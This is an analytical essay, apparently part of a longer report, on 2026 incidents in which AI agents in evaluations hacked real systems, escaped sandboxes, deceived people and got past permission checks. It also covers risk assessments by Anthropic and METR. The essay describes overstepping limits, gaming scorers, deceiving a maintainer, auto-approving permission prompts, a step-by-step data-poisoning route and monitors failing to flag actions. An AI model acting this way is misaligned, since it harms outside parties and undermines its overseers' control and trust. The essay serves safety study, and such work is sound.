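OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", meaning evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls and do dangerous things no human told them to do. A more sceptical reading is that OpenAI secured its network badly and then described the result dramatically.

The sceptics have plenty of evidence. Many sandboxes shared one password, and the most dangerous tests could reach a service connected to the internet. Staff saw the warnings and did not follow them up. A human intruder could have exploited all of this, and OpenAI itself says that the old fundamentals, such as giving each program as little access as possible and keeping networks separate, are as vital as ever.

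OpenAI also stood to benefit from the story, because a model capable of getting out of its sandbox sounds impressive. The security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the July disclosure was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". That seems a fair description of the July statement, but it fits the August report less well. OpenAI is unlikely to have admitted for publicity that staff saw the message board in June and let the test continue.

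Bad security explains how the agents could get out, but not why they tried, or why hundreds of them joined an attack that many recognised as outside their task. Companies normally defend their networks against outsiders, but here the attacker was the system being tested. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes the incident as the first publicly known case of an autonomous AI system planning and carrying out such an attack, and complains that few people seemed ready to face its implications.

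The events of early July are the best evidence that this was not an ordinary failure. Engineers found a flaw, fixed it and rebuilt the service, as good practice recommends. Two days later the agents escaped again through flaws that nobody knew about. An assessor who hears that the developer has fixed a flaw should ask what would happen if there were another.

The incident is weaker evidence about AI systems seizing control. The agents were trying to pass a test. They mostly tried to fool an automated scorer and only rarely seemed to be hiding from people, and OpenAI's report describes no attempt to copy their own weights. But 66 of the 100 agents whose motives the investigators classified showed a broader interest in acquiring credentials or shared infrastructure. Such access is useful for almost any goal, including much worse ones. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would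 have gone further in other circumstances.

One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". The second part is speculation, but the way people discovered these agents gives it some weight. The agents crashed a service that other people needed, left tens of thousands of messages where staff could have read them, and set off alarms at two companies. Agents that used Artifactory more sparingly might not have caused the outage on 4 July, and agents that left OpenAI's own network alone would not have triggered the alarm on 19 July.

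## Other tests that reached real systems

OpenAI's agents had to break out of their sandbox before they could attack Hugging Face. In most of the other incidents that developers and testers disclosed in 2026, the agents already had internet access. In some, the sandbox had an open connection that nobody knew about. In others, the testers had given the agents access on purpose, and the agents used it for things nobody had asked for. A stronger sandbox might have held OpenAI's agents, but it would have made no difference in these other cases.

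### Open connections that nobody knew about

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs, all of them hacking tests in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped its hacking tests the same day, after finding suspicious records. By the next day it had found three incidents across six runs. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July.

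In all six runs the model had to retrieve a flag, as in ExploitGym, this time from a machine on a made-up company's network. Irregular, an outside company that works with Anthropic on such evaluations, provided the test environments. The models were told that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines had a live connection, and neither company knew. The instructions also set no limits on where a model could look for the flag. The models had their safety training but ran without the filters that block hacking in the public versions.

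The search relied partly on AI agents and missed a set of records. In August, while assembling material for METR to review, Anthropic's staff found a fourth incident, from January. They then widened the search to about 481 million records of many kinds. Claude read the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic published the results on 9 September with a much longer analysis.

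| Claude model | Runs | What it did to real systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's details | It used up its budget |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Copied a company's user data and, in one run, deleted an account | In that run, the company's system stopped responding |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package that ran on 15 systems, then entered a security firm's database | The session timed out |
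| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into one company's application | The model stopped |

Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of work. Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed any of them at the time. By the time it published the July report, Anthropic had contacted two of the three companies in it, and neither had noticed. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

The July report highlighted how differently three models reacted to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 came across a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. In all four runs it recognised that the company was real and carried on anyway, and in two it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

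Mythos 5 tried to publish its package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. It needed an email account to do so. It tried and failed to find money for a phone number to open one, and eventually found an email provider that did not require a number. Early on, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers it encountered gave the year as 2026, and never changed that conclusion. When security scanners installed the package, it interpreted them as scripted parts of the exercise.

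An automatic 24-hour limit shut down the machine that the internal research model was targeting. The model then looked for the flag elsewhere, scanning about 9,000 other targets and breaking into one, mistaking the whole internet for a replica. Late in the run it recognised the name of a real company and stopped.

The package did less harm than the figure of 15 systems suggests. Anthropic now believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages to check them, and PyPI removed the package within an hour. But until then, the package had no equivalent of the trial staff who control a drug's supply, and a single run exposed every system that downloaded it.

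### Access given on purpose

Days before Anthropic's report, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had similar trouble, although its internet connection was intentional. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on one of two simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as it usually did in hacking tests, and had switched off the developers' filters.

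In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. An agent also left public messages that offered to work with others on the same challenge and explained how to reuse the accounts it had set up. Later agents found the accounts and used them.

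AISI's security staff noticed the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, because data was leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. They ended every run within an hour of the alert. AISI found no resulting harm, but it admits that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on watchful people because there was no technical barrier. The agents already had enough access for what they were attempting, and none tried to break out of the sandbox into AISI's own systems.

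AISI's instructions had encouraged persistence. They included the line "Don’t give up if your first approach doesn’t work", according to a reader's comment on Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). In some runs AISI had also accidentally supplied the wrong task description, which made the challenge look impossible within its rules. But agents misbehaved in some runs with the correct description too, so this error cannot be the whole explanation. The instructions did not forbid deceiving people, because AISI had not seen a clear need to tell models with safety training not to. AISI had judged open access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and it concedes that it was too slow to revisit that judgement. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* adds that a private cybersecurity tester disclosed a similar problem at about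 the same time.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes milder cases. During tests and internal use, Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites, run commands on an outside server, reached data that should have required a fee or an access token, and got round the limits on its tool for fetching web pages. In the last two cases it got past barriers, though weak ones. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic rates the impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less serious than the hacking incidents.

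In one case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It landed on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions forbade logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out forms. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached the police. They learned of it from Anthropic 81 days later, going by the dates in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), and called the delay unacceptable.

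A list of forbidden actions still allows anything its writers did not think of. Permitting only listed actions would have prevented the tip but made the test narrower.

### What one run in 23,500 means

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, which sounds reassuringly rare. Suppose that every future run carried this risk independently of the others. The chance that 100,000 runs would include at least one intrusion is

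1 − (1 − 6/141,006)^100,000 ≈ 99%

and the expected number is about four. Anthropic's review covered more runs than that, so at the scale on which large developers test, a failure this rare is close to certain.

The runs were not independent, however. Four of the six were attempts at the same test, and all four went wrong because of the same open connection and coincidence of names. If those four count as one event, the rate falls to three in 141,006 and the 99% becomes 88%. Even three overstates the number of independent events, because all three happened in one partner's environments after one misunderstanding.

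An invented example shows how much a shared fault matters. Suppose a developer carries out all 100,000 runs in one test environment, which has a one-in-ten chance of having an unnoticed connection. The average rate is the same as before, but the chance of any intrusion is now at most 10%. If the connection is there, the developer should expect about 43 intrusions instead of four. A long clean record is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Each run may have avoided an intrusion independently, or they may all have been clean because that environment happened to have no connection, and the next environment might have one.

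The figure of one in 23,500 is also not a general rate of escape, because the connection was open and none of the six runs broke out of anything. The rate depends heavily on which records are counted. The January incident brings the number of runs to seven, but it came from records outside the original 141,006, so the total has to rise too. Counting all 481 million records in the wider search would lower the rate to one in 69 million, mostly because so many of those records had nothing to do with hacking or the internet.

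The rate varies even more with the model and the task. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 acted outside its task in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. That is nearly 5,000 times the rate in Anthropic's review, although AISI counted some less serious actions and all its agents had internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains why hacking tests are unusually prone to such actions. The tests favour models that persist, probe their surroundings and work around obstacles, and testers run them many thousands of times. An agent that answers customers' letters would presumably act outside its task far less often, but nobody can calculate its rate from these figures.

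### Anthropic's change of mind

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the match between a model's behaviour and what its developers want). The models had been given false information, and the newest of the three stopped when it detected the error. This gave the company "cautious optimism".

In its September analysis, Anthropic withdrew much of that and admitted that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It now described two faults in the models themselves. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even when this could do harm.

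The evidence came largely from replaying the incidents. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the surrounding context, and the copies judged 79% to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so after only about 1% of its actions. The researchers also restarted the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, after adding evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of replays, as often as before. It stopped going ahead only when told outright that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays.

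Further proof that the company was real did not change Opus 4.7's behavior, because the model had already identified it as real. Adding a notice that access was not permitted reduced the share of replays in which the model touched the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining access was only reading. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced the share to zero.

The finding about the research model weakens the July account most, because it means the good behaviour that set the newest model apart in July may have been luck. Researchers replayed the moment at which the research model had recognised a real company and stopped. It stopped within the next ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If each later decision was a fresh chance to stop, it might well have stopped eventually, but Anthropic does not know whether the model works that way.

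Anthropic then built imitation tests to compare its models. The first was a hacking challenge that could not be solved within its rules. Researchers counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package or breaking into an outsider's system. The second gave models ordinary software tasks that they could not finish without going outside their sandbox.

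| Claude model | Severe harm in the hacking test | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 did unusually badly in the hacking test, which ran 150 times. Anthropic also describes it as the model most likely to leave its sandbox, although by the company's figures Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave more often. The newest models are much better at staying inside the sandbox. In the hacking test, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5 but no better than the models of early 2026.

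These percentages do not predict behaviour in real use. An AI auditor ran the hacking test and tried to draw out bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give. Whenever a model did severe harm, it had correctly concluded that the systems or people it was dealing with were fake. That conclusion is hard to fault, but it is worrying that Mythos 5 reached the same one on the real internet, where it was wrong.

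### Operational error or misaligned behaviour

The case for operational error is strong. Anthropic still believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the sandboxes had been isolated as intended. Some of the models also had no good way to give up. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised this and tried to end the task, but another configuration mistake stopped the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times. When researchers gave the research model a penalty-free way to abandon the task just after its target had disappeared, it took the offer every time within four turns. Chan, in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, quotes an outside expert, Gan, who thinks nobody should be surprised when an AI with a goal and a free choice of methods goes beyond what people intended.

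AISI's test is harder to explain this way, because models with the same kind of access behaved very differently. Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in nine of 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. If the choice of model made no difference, there would be only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of Mythos 5 accounting for at least nine of the ten bad runs. That figure overstates the evidence somewhat, because some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind. The other five models' 44 clean runs are also limited evidence, since they are compatible with a misbehaviour rate of up to 6.6%. Still, the choice of model clearly seems to matter.

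Anthropic has a partial explanation of why Mythos 5 was worse. The company trained two versions, one of which practised on impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. Anthropic chose the version without this training because employees found it much more usable, although it scored slightly worse on safety tests. The company now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of them averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5.

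Training can also make this behaviour worse. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that allowed cheating. In a simplified imitation of the Hugging Face attack, that model attacked in 38% of runs, while none of eight ordinary Claude models attacked. This fits OpenAI's explanation that its own agents had earned rewards for similar shortcuts. But Anthropic could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, so flawed training is only a likely contributor.

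The incidents required both the open connection, which put real systems within the agents' reach, and the agents' behaviour, which determined what happened to those systems. When a test does not need the internet, removing the connection is the better safeguard because isolation does not depend on how the model behaves. Someone has to check that the connection is closed in every environment and at every contractor. Telling a model that it has no internet access does not isolate it, and here it probably made matters worse by giving the models a reason to dismiss what they saw.

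When a task needs outside access, confinement depends partly on the model's own restraint, and these incidents give little reason to rely on that. Better training can make harmful actions rarer, but it does not limit how much damage one of them can do.

The same fault in a model can also keep a safeguard from catching it. Anthropic ran one of its AI monitoring systems on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

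## Judging the risk from internal use

After a hacking test, evaluators record the score and have little further use for what the agent produced, including any flags it found. When a company uses agents internally, it keeps their work. Agents write the code that trains the next model, repair security software and run safety experiments, and if one of them sabotages this work, the damage can last long after the agent has stopped. Halting a drug trial protects everyone who has not yet taken the drug, but switching off an agent does not protect a later model that has already learned from its work.

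Kwon and Casper write that the systems a company runs privately today shape what it sells later. They also doubt that any single check is enough for an agent with such wide access, because filtering its instructions, reviewing its output or auditing it occasionally will each miss part of the combined risk.

A model used inside the company that built it can have very wide access. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that staff used Claude Mythos Preview throughout research, training and security, sometimes with little human interaction. The model had no permission to manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to attempt most of the kinds of sabotage that worried Anthropic. The company said that limited access alone was not enough to rule out any of them.

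### How one model could corrupt the next

Anthropic examined six routes by which the model might do lasting harm. One of them, poisoning the training data of a later model, depends almost entirely on internal use. It would have to go roughly like this:

1. Staff assign the model to write or edit data on which they will train its successor.
2. The model wants the successor to pursue some aim that the company does not share, at least in certain situations.
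3. It adds examples that teach this aim. It needs enough of them to change the successor, but few enough suspicious ones that nobody starts an investigation.
4. The examples get past the company's checks. Anthropic runs automatic filters over much of its training data, though not all, and staff read samples.
5. The successor learns the aim but behaves well in testing, because the tests do not include the situations that bring it out.
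6. Staff trust the successor and give it similar work, perhaps including the monitoring of other models.

Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview is unlikely to poison a later model's training data, mainly because the company had seen essentially no sign that it had a motive to make a later model both misaligned and deceptive. Its known fault was taking reckless shortcuts to finish tasks, and poisoning data does not help with that. It would also need to produce more bad examples than fit into one session, so a single lapse would not be enough.

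Anthropic has less confidence in its data checks, which it rates as a weak safeguard. It gives the same rating to relying on better audits to catch a poisoned successor later.

This route covers only deliberate poisoning. A later model can also pick up habits by training on ordinary records of an earlier model's work, and Anthropic notes that such traits often carry over. It sets that possibility aside here because the earlier model would not have done anything wrong. For someone judging the later model, though, accidental transfer seems more likely than deliberate poisoning because it requires no plan or concealment.

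### An experiment in which cheating led to sabotage

The motive is the hardest part of that story to believe, since no company sets out to train a saboteur. A study Anthropic published in November 2025 shows how a motive could develop anyway. The researchers taught a model, at an early stage of its training, about ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, which they chose from Anthropic's own training because the model could cheat on them.

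The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. In one test, it worked as a coding agent on the study's own software and was asked to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking. It tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

After safety training on ordinary chat conversations, the model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. An assessor who tested it only in chat would have missed the problem. One remedy that worked was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this exercise. It still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%, presumably because it no longer learned to think of itself as breaking rules. Anthropic used this technique, called inoculation prompting, as a backup measure when training Mythos Preview.

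The researchers gave the model knowledge of how to cheat and picked tasks that rewarded cheating, so the 12% is not an estimate for any model in use. In similar work, Anthropic found that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce subtle or consistent misalignment. But that work used Claude Sonnet 4-generation models, and the company admits that this greatly limits what it can conclude about the far more capable Mythos Preview.

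The experiment does show that reward hacking, a common training fault, can lead to a tendency to sabotage without anyone intending it. Reward hacking also occurs in real training, including that of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

### Means, motive and opportunity at four companies

A model with a motive still needs the ability to do harm and a chance of getting away with it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assessed whether the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment.

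Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company's internal use rather than one model just before its launch, so it can repeat the assessment whether or not the company releases a model.

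METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the evidence. To judge whether AI agents had the means to carry out a rogue deployment, the evaluators used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own systems. The agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent, all of which a rogue deployment would need to last.

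METR judged motive mainly from real incidents, some of which the companies had reported to it privately. When a task was hard, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete it or appear to have completed it. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. As for opportunity, the companies' monitoring had caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied.

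METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but that they could not have made one highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from a company that actively investigated, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

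The July attack on Hugging Face fits that picture fairly well. OpenAI had launched all the agents itself, so they were not strictly a rogue deployment, but they organised an unauthorised attack and left plenty of traces. METR's conclusion depends on the company investigating, though, and OpenAI was slow to act on its warnings.

### What METR left out

METR limited its conclusion to rogue deployments and did not assess indirect ways of undermining human control. For example, a model could poison training data while doing a task that staff had assigned it, without running an unauthorised agent. A company could therefore do well on METR's questions and still be exposed to the sabotage most likely to carry over into later models.

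The companies could also withdraw silently at any time before they approved the release of their private information. Readers can't know whether any company besides the four named took part and left, or how the option to leave affected what METR asked for. If a company is more likely to withdraw after a bad result, the published results will look better than the full set.

The agreements gave the companies no right to approve the final report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. The companies could still remove private information, and METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the removed material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It discloses all this and stands by its conclusions.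 One reader commented below the published summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation", which fairly describes any voluntary arrangement.

These limits weaken the reassuring part of the conclusion more than the worrying part. Companies had little reason to remove evidence that their agents were harmless, so any important material that is missing would probably make the agents look more dangerous or the safeguards weaker.

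### Anthropic's ratings

Anthropic has published its own assessments since October 2025, and they can be followed from one to the next:

| Published | Main models | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
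| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

In the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) gave two main reasons for the rating. They were moderately confident that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals, and that it could not reliably carry out complicated sabotage without being caught. They did not think these reasons were enough on their own, so they also examined the most likely routes to harm one by one. An internal team and METR reviewed the work, and both agreed with the level of risk but questioned parts of the argument and evidence.

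Opus 4 had been on sale for about five months by then. A drug developer completes animal tests before anyone takes the drug, but this assessment covered a model already in wide use. It was practice for a requirement that Anthropic's policy would apply only to more capable models.

The pilot's scope looks too narrow in hindsight. Anthropic (2025) limited it to sabotage and excluded lesser faults, such as flattering users or writing code that passes a test without solving the problem. A month later, the company's own experiment linked writing such code to sabotage.

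In February 2026 Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 much the same rating. METR (2026) reviewed that assessment in March, and its main disagreement was over evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. If a model behaves well because it recognises the test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of what it will do at work.

In its April assessment, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model it had released and also the riskiest. It explained that the model was more capable and worked with less supervision, so its faults, though rarer, could do more damage. For each of the six routes to harm, the company listed the factors that made harm less likely and rated how much reassurance each one gave.

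| Route to harm | Moderate factors | Weak factors |
|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose, a little at a time | 2 | 2 |
| Spoiling a few important safety experiments | 2 | 1 |
| Hiding security holes in code for later models to use | 3 | 0 |
| Poisoning the training data of later models | 1 | 2 |
| Self-exfiltration | 2 | 2 |
| A lasting rogue deployment | 1 | 3 |

Anthropic did not rate any of the 21 factors as strong. Several moderate factors can together give good protection if they fail for different reasons. But the model's apparent lack of harmful intent appears in all six rows, so one mistake about its intentions would weaken the case against every route.

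Mythos Preview's lack of intent is only a weak factor against a rogue deployment. Anthropic thought it somewhat plausible that the model would start one just to get around a permission or usage limit while finishing a task, but had no evidence that it would then use the deployment for anything harmful. METR has likewise observed agents overstepping their limits to complete tasks but not, so far, to gain power.

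### Why the rating rose to "low"

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its risk rating in August because of recent cybersecurity incidents. The assessment covers the models that existed on 15 July. The most capable was Model 2, which Anthropic did not plan to release. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that staff already used it heavily to write software and generate training data. Model 2 therefore had the best opportunity of these models to poison its successors, even without being released to customers.

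Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. The report then argues that the expected harm from their known faults is low, that a severe hidden fault affecting all their behaviour is very unlikely, and that the company would probably limit the damage from faults that appear only in some situations. Another claim is that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways harm could occur.

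The claim about a severe hidden fault rests on four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, attempts to create misaligned models on purpose, a review of how these models were trained, and tests of their behaviour. Anthropic describes the conclusion from each line as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and from all four together as "very unlikely". This is sound only if the four can go wrong separately. Suppose each would wrongly reassure the company 30% of the time when a hidden fault existed. If they failed independently, all four would do so together less than 1% of the time:

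0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081

If all four failed for the same reason, the figure would stay at 30%. This could happen if a model was good at hiding its intentions, because it might have fooled the testers, the people reviewing its training and everyone who used its predecessors. Anthropic lists stronger covert abilities and greater evaluation awareness among the ways it could be wrong.

The same document discloses mistakes in the company's procedures. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz highlights a case where agents with access to sensitive resources ran without restrictions or monitoring. Because those agents weren't monitored, the absence of alarms is not evidence that they behaved well.

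### METR's review in October

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of the August assessment. Their best guess was also that the risk was low. They believed this mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

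This review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's document. Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it made no cuts, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. That is some reason to trust their criticism.

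The shared rating therefore hides a serious disagreement about the reasons for it. Unlike the limit on harm in a drug trial, protection that comes from limited capability disappears as the models improve, even if nobody relaxes the safeguards.

In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure. An argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited depends most on good measurements when the model is close to the limit, which seems to be when they are hardest to get.

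A related dispute concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, which matters because AI agents that do more of the research could spoil more of it. Anthropic said in August that AI had not yet doubled the pace of progress, though it had become less confident of this. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

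METR had much greater access for that work, but readers did not. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR could freely state its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing. Outsiders can therefore learn what METR thinks, but they have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

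### What a clean record is worth

None of these assessments identified a case in which a model had sabotaged its developer's research to bring about a later disaster. How much comfort to take from this depends on how likely such sabotage would have been to show. Let *p* be the probability, before looking at the record, that a model has a hidden tendency to sabotage. Let *d* be the chance that this tendency would have produced a sign that somebody noticed. If a harmless model always has a clean record, the probability that remains after seeing one is

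*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

Suppose *p* is 5%. If the tendency would have had a 90% chance of coming to light, months without trouble lower the probability to about 0.5%. If it would have had only a 20% chance, the same record lowers the probability only to about 4%, so the assessor learns very little from it.

Anthropic in effect argued that *d* is high. It believed that Mythos Preview could not keep secrets well enough to avoid detection across all the settings where staff had tested and used it. This argument is reasonable for a clumsy model, but it gets weaker as models become more capable. If two models have equally clean records, the more capable one deserves less trust. METR's doubts in October were essentially about *d*.

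*d* depends on whether someone looks as well as on the model. When Anthropic rated Opus 4.6 in February, it did not know that an early version had broken into an outsider's machine the month before. Knowing might not have changed the rating, because the intrusion was reckless hacking rather than a plot against safety research. But the intrusion was recorded in the company's own files and the model had made no great effort to hide it, whereas subtle sabotage of an experiment would be harder to find.

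Anthropic also does not attach numbers to its ratings. It is most concerned about sabotage that would greatly increase the chance of a later catastrophe, for example by half or more, but it does not say whether a "very low" risk of such sabotage means one in a thousand or one in a million. Only a disaster could prove such a rating wrong. The move to "low" does show that Anthropic is willing to change its rating when the evidence gets worse.

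Assessments can establish more about what agents are unable to do. METR's finding that agents could not have sustained a large rogue deployment against a determined company is more reliable than a judgement about their intentions, because it rests on tasks that they tried and did badly. It applies only to the models METR tested. METR published the finding 64 days after its assessment period ended, and METR's review of Anthropic's August report came out 97 days after the date that report covers. By the time an outsider confirms that one model was safe enough, staff may have moved on to a more capable one.

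An assessor can ask a developer how it arrived at its value of *d*. One way to estimate *d* is to train a harmful tendency into several models and see whether auditors who have not been told about it can find it. If they find it in nine models out of ten, a clean audit is useful evidence, at least for faults like the planted ones and models no better at hiding them. Without such a figure, "we have seen no sign of sabotage" could mean either that there was none or that the company was unlikely to notice it.

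## Starting small, watching and stopping

Developers usually have to start using a model before they have outside confirmation that it is safe. Researchers testing a new drug are in the same position, so they give a small dose, watch the volunteer and stop at the first serious reaction. AI developers introduced or tightened several similar measures in 2026, most of them after that summer's incidents.

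### What a small dose of AI would be

A drug's dose is a single number, and a smaller dose nearly always does less. An AI agent's exposure depends on several things, including how capable the model is, what its tools and passwords can affect, how many copies are running and how long each one works. A developer can start low on any of them. With staged permissions, for example, an agent might first only read code, then change a private copy in a sandbox, and much later change the code everyone uses.

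An agent's permissions can't be reduced as smoothly as a drug dose, though. If one password opens the whole code repository, an agent with that password can do as much damage as an agent with ten passwords.

An agent can also sometimes expand its own permissions, whereas a volunteer in a drug trial cannot raise their own dose. Anthropic describes an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that tried to start a second agent with the permission checks switched off. When the software blocked this, the model started the second agent with the normal checks and wrote a script that pressed the approval key whenever a check appeared. A permission limit is only useful if the agent cannot approve its own requests. Anthropic's monitoring found that the model started agents with looser permissions than the user probably wanted in fewer than one in 10,000 responses.

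Developers can also train and test at a smaller scale first. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller-scale training and tests. A weaker model will probably do less damage if it misbehaves, and it may expose faulty training tasks. But it cannot reveal a fault that depends on abilities it lacks, just as tests on the monkeys could not show what TGN1412 would do to people.

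A developer can also widen the group of users gradually, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview to its staff before any customers. This keeps outsiders away from a new model, but the first users, though few, can connect it to the company's code and training data.

### The 24-hour review

The closest thing to a sentinel volunteer is the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before Anthropic's staff could use it in their agent tools. During that day only a small testing group had the model. The team looked for harmful goals and found none, but it noticed some warning signs. The model was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor flagging them. It sometimes invented steps it had not carried out, and it knowingly submitted incorrect proofs to hard mathematical problems.

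Anthropic went ahead anyway, and calls the review a "coarse go/no-go check" on the most acute risks. For TGN1412, a 24-hour wait would have been ample, because a drug keeps acting in the volunteer's body during the wait. A model does nothing unless someone is using it, so the length of the wait matters much less than the number and variety of tasks it attempts in that time, and a small testing group limits both. Anthropic plans to rehearse future reviews on earlier snapshots and to run more of the tests inside the tools its staff use.

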